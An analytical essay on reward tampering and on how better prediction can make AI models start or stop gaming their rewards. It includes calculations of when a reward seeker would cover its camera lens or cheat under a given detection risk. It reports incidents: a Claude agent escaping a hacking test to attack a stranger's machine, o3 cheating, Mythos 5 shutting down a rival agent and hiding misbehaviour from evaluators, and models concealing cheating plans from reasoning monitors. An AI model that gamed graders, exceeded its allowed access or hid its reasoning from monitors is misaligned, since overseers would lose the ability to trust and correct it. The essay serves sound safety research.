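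Part of that wiring registers reward. At first, the states of this circuit and the reward sensor predict the agent's reward equally well. Once the agent does something that makes the two states differ, it finds that the circuit predicts better. It can then get reward more reliably by tampering with the circuit than by doing anything in the outside world. The agent makes no mistake at any point, and its designers would count each discovery as progress if they were testing how well it understood its surroundings.

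Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) base a general argument on the same kind of test in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two models explain the agent's past rewards equally well. In the "distal" model, the reward is the number on the box, and in the "proximal" model, it is the number the camera reads. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Because the reward comes through the camera, the test will support the proximal model.

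This experiment is worth trying long before the agent is 77 per cent sure of the result, because it can go back to work if the test fails. Suppose the robot gives a probability p to the photograph working. If it works, the robot leaves it up and collects a total of 10. If it doesn't, assume the robot earns nothing for one step and then mops for ever, which is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Trying the photograph beats mopping when

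$$10p + 6.3(1-p) > 7,$$

which holds once p is more than about 19 per cent. With a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the figure falls to 2.3 per cent, since one lost step matters less to a patient robot. A risk of shutdown during the test would raise both figures.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument rests on several assumptions. The agent must think of hypotheses at least as well as people do and plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes running experiments when they are worthwhile. Its design must not strongly favour the distal model, and it must not have to give up much to run the test. The agent must also have some way to take control of the signal and be able to outwit people who try to stop it. From these assumptions, they conclude that the agent would probably intervene in the provision of its reward, with catastrophic consequences, because it could always use more resources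 to make the signal a little safer.

Turner's case against reward optimisers applies to the first step. If training has produced a network that cares about clean floors, the distal and proximal models are two theories about how its training worked, and the network has no reason to act on either. This objection is weak against agents that plan by comparing predicted rewards. Designers can also reject the assumption that nothing favours the distal model, as Everitt and Hutter do with a constraint that forbids the experiment.

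An agent with a perfectly accurate world model doesn't need to test whether tampering works, because its model already predicts the result. So as a reward seeker's predictions improve, it can go from not having thought of tampering, to testing it, to knowing in advance that it will work.

### One improvement, three results

The same gain in accuracy can either stop an agent from doing damage or cause it to start. The table compares three cases, using the robot's usual discount of 0.9. In the first, a rough model predicts that the robot will see better after smashing its camera and will average a reward of 0.8. In the second, the model predicts a 50 per cent chance that the photograph will work, and no reward if it fails. In the third, the model predicts a 75 per cent chance that taping up a picture of a clean floor will clean the office.

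| Action | Value by the rough model | Value by an accurate model | Value of mopping | Effect of better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker drops an anvil on itself | 8 | 0 | 7 | It stops |
| Reward seeker covers its lens | 5 | 10 | 7 | It starts |
| Floor cleaner covers its lens | 8 | 2 | 7 | It stops |

In all three cases, the accurate model makes the robot more successful by its own standard. The designers want the same outcome as the robot in the anvil case, at least while its rewards are positive, and in the floor cleaner case, because they managed to write down the right goal. The robot's success harms the designers only in the middle row. Someone who saw only the first and third rows might well conclude that wireheading comes from ignorance.

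### Errors of prediction in commercial models

Language models also fail their customers in more than one way. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a stranger's machine during a hacking test in January 2026. The model had accidentally broken its target and tried eight times to leave the exercise before it got onto the internet, which it was not supposed to be able to reach. It seems to have believed the stranger's machine was part of the test. Only 1 per cent of its reasoning blocks mentioned the possibility that the target belonged to an unrelated third party, and when Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it never said this was likely.

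A more accurate model of the world might have prevented the attack. (The wish to finish the test may have biased the belief, and Anthropic blames "biased reasoning" for such incidents.) OpenAI's o3, by contrast, planned to cheat on a task and said when asked that the user wouldn't want this, so it didn't lack an accurate picture of the user.

Developers respond to reliability pressure partly by improving models' predictions. They lower a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, reduce its factual errors, and improve its calibration, so that the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. They also change behaviour directly by training models on users' complaints, repairing graders that accept wrong answers, and penalising gaming when they detect it. The two kinds of work overlap, since a developer may reduce factual errors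 by rewarding a model for answering "I don't know" instead of guessing.

Customers mostly notice the result. Yann Dubois of OpenAI attributes the sudden usefulness of AI tools to reliability in *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview in thetranscriptdesk that also covers cutting the error rate at each step. Small gains add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 100 steps without an error in 37 per cent of attempts, and one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time does so in 90 per cent. The arithmetic is the same whether the errors come from bad predictions or from a bad objective.

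### Pretraining loss

The nearest thing to an improvement in prediction alone is the record that OpenAI published in November 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which are networks that have been through pretraining only. The measure is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

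where the x's are the successive tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text that the model has not seen, and p is the probability it gave to each one before seeing it. A lower number means better prediction. Nothing in the formula refers to what the model should do, or to whether anyone would like it.

On OpenAI's own code, L was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, with an L of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as in the formula, the geometric average of the probabilities assigned to the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent.

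In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate and would take about one at the later rate.

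Hardly anyone denies that the newest models predict text much better than those of a year ago, but there is some dispute over the reasons. OpenAI credits long-term investment in research and computing power, with a smaller contribution from AI itself. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that the chart doesn't correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. These doubts affect forecasts of how fast loss will fall.

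A model can predict text well without predicting the world well. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that, according to Google DeepMind researchers, a low perplexity score, which indicates good text prediction, doesn't prove accuracy. People write many false things, and a good text predictor has to predict those too. To do so, it must keep track of who believes what, so it could represent the truth and still continue a mistaken author's sentence with the mistake.

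Developers train every base model further before they sell it, so customers never see the effect of lower loss by itself. But the two stages can be separated. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, points out that loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese summary of the reply, GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. Their scores on an index of general capability were 127, 142.5 and 149, respectively. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

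The strong responsiveness of o3 to its grader also developed during reinforcement learning. Better pretraining can't explain that change, because the early and late checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues compared had the same pretraining. This is the best evidence from real models that what a model pursues can change greatly while its basic ability to predict text stays the same.

Improving prediction may also change other things about a model. A base model that predicts better has also learned more about graders, tests and the habits of AI companies, and reinforcement learning can draw on that knowledge. OpenAI expects further reductions in loss to make models more aware of being tested or trained, and to weaken the main methods of auditing their alignment. If the models care about their scores, this is the middle row of the table on an industrial scale. If they care about their users,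 the same knowledge could help them notice when a test fails to measure what users want.

### Customers who object to gaming

The market rewards more than accurate prediction. A customer who buys a program that passes its tests but doesn't work has a complaint whether the model misunderstood the task or cheated. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing code that recent AI agents had written for a standard benchmark. Companies that sell coding agents have good reason to close that gap, which means training models on something closer to what maintainers want.

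Developers have put effort into alignment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's recorded working time on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, and grew faster after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company also counts signs of misalignment at successive steps of reinforcement learning and uses the counts in deciding whether to continue.

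Published figures suggest that gaming has become less common, at least on the developers' own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) compared them with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which often wrote code that handled only the cases in the tests. On average, Opus 4 did this 67 per cent less and Sonnet 4 69 per cent less. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic reported fewer overeager and mistaken actions from Mythos than from any previous model.

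For the models of late 2026, Anthropic's automated misalignment score gives a broader measure, which covers more than gaming and is not a rate. It falls as the pretrained models get larger:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

These numbers count against the simple prediction that more capable models will always behave worse. They also fit the counter-argument that a model which understands more will want better things, but larger models may simply learn more from the training that all four models received to make them behave well. Kaplan himself warns that the models' growing awareness of being tested makes the results harder to interpret. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company as saying that "safer than its predecessor" means a model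 "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

Other evidence from 2026 suggests the opposite. In an August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes an experiment behind the report in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good ratings. Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. The experiments also revealed attempts to hide bad behaviour from the evaluation and to worsen another agent's rating. The conditions were extreme and designed to provoke such behaviour, so the results give little indication of how often it happens in ordinary use.

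### What penalties teach

Reliability pressure may change an agent's behaviour without changing its objective. Suppose the cleaning robot's designers repair its scoring program so that covering its lens with a photograph scores nothing. The reward seeker goes back to mopping because mopping now scores higher, but it would cover its lens again if it found a picture that the new program accepted. Because the robot's objective is already fixed, the repair removes only one way to game the score. Repairing the grader of a language model that is still in training may do more, since the grader's scores help determine which motives the model develops. An early repair could prevent a habit of gaming from forming.

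Another problem with penalties is that they apply only to gaming that somebody detects. Suppose a model gets a reward of 0.7 for honest work, 1 for cheating unnoticed, and −1 for cheating and getting caught. If the chance of getting caught is d, the average reward for cheating is (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d, which is higher than the reward for honest work whenever d is below 15 per cent. Suppose the model then gets 100 tasks, with a 50 per cent chance of getting caught cheating on 60 of them and a 5 per cent chance on the other 40.

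| What the model knows about the risk | Tasks on which it cheats | Cheats caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it ignores the penalty | 100 | 32 |
| The average risk, 32 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| The risk of each task | 40 | 2 |

A model that predicts only the average risk never cheats. When its predictions improve enough to distinguish the tasks, it starts to cheat on 40 of them. Compared with the model that ignored the penalty, it has 94 per cent fewer detected cheats but only 60 per cent fewer cheats in total.

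The example assumes a model that already pursues reward and calculates its chances. But training adjusts a network in small steps, and a general habit of leaving the tests alone may be easier to learn than one that applies only under supervision. If the model can't tell which tasks are supervised, it can learn only the general habit. Whether penalties teach honesty or caution therefore depends partly on how well the model predicts supervision.

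Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) came close to a direct test in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could cheat on. A second model read the first model's written reasoning and lowered the reward when that reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the first model still cheated at a substantial rate, but its written reasoning no longer revealed the plan. Penalizing the cheating itself, rather than the written evidence of it, might have worked better if the developers had another way to detect it.

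Models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. In November 2026, METR's researchers had AI agents compare 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability, and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart. They often notice that an environment looks fake or that a task looks like a trap. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken the evidence from their good behaviour.

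OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. This doesn't fit the idea that models have merely learned to be careful, because a model that behaved well only to avoid being caught should have respected warnings more in the tests. OpenAI suggests that part of the explanation is how a model interprets the test's purpose. For example, it may treat getting past the warning as the goal, as o3 may have done on some of METR's tasks. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use.

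Penalties can therefore teach a model caution, as they did in Baker and colleagues' experiment, but they sometimes teach more than that. Neither finding shows what a model would do if it were sure of escaping detection and had a lot to gain, which is the situation where a reward seeker and an honest model would differ most.

### METR's review and Christiano's warning

A review that METR published in October 2026 discusses such situations. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It judged the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. In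 *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes the review as agreeing with Anthropic's conclusion but questioning its method.

METR's reason matters more here than its conclusion. If the models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, each improvement in prediction removes some of that protection, and their objectives may not improve at the same rate. The robot that doubted its photograph would work was safe for a similar reason.

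Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, gave a stronger warning in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. The central claim of *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) is that present training methods produce models that want high scores. These models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano sees the attack on Hugging Face as following almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim for full control.

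BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes the board member as saying "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), he admits he has no model that could reliably assign a probability to this.

The premise about high scores is also less certain than the warning implies. Højmark and colleagues' experiments support it for only a few models, and don't show whether those models want the score for its own sake. Models with many separate, narrow habits would also cheat on tests, but they would be less likely to combine their cheating into a plan for taking control. If Christiano is right about the motive, though, better prediction makes that motive more dangerous, and the danger could grow quickly if pretraining loss keeps falling at its current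 rate.

Pachocki proposes that developers limit prediction itself by agreeing not to go below a set level of loss until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone could push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, where flawed reward environments can directly teach a model to chase scores. Such a limit would also have stopped GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876 and a capability score of 137, before it stopped o3, which scored 149 with a higher loss. Kaplan would rather combine capability tests on finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors, and a delay before companies use a new model to help build its successor.
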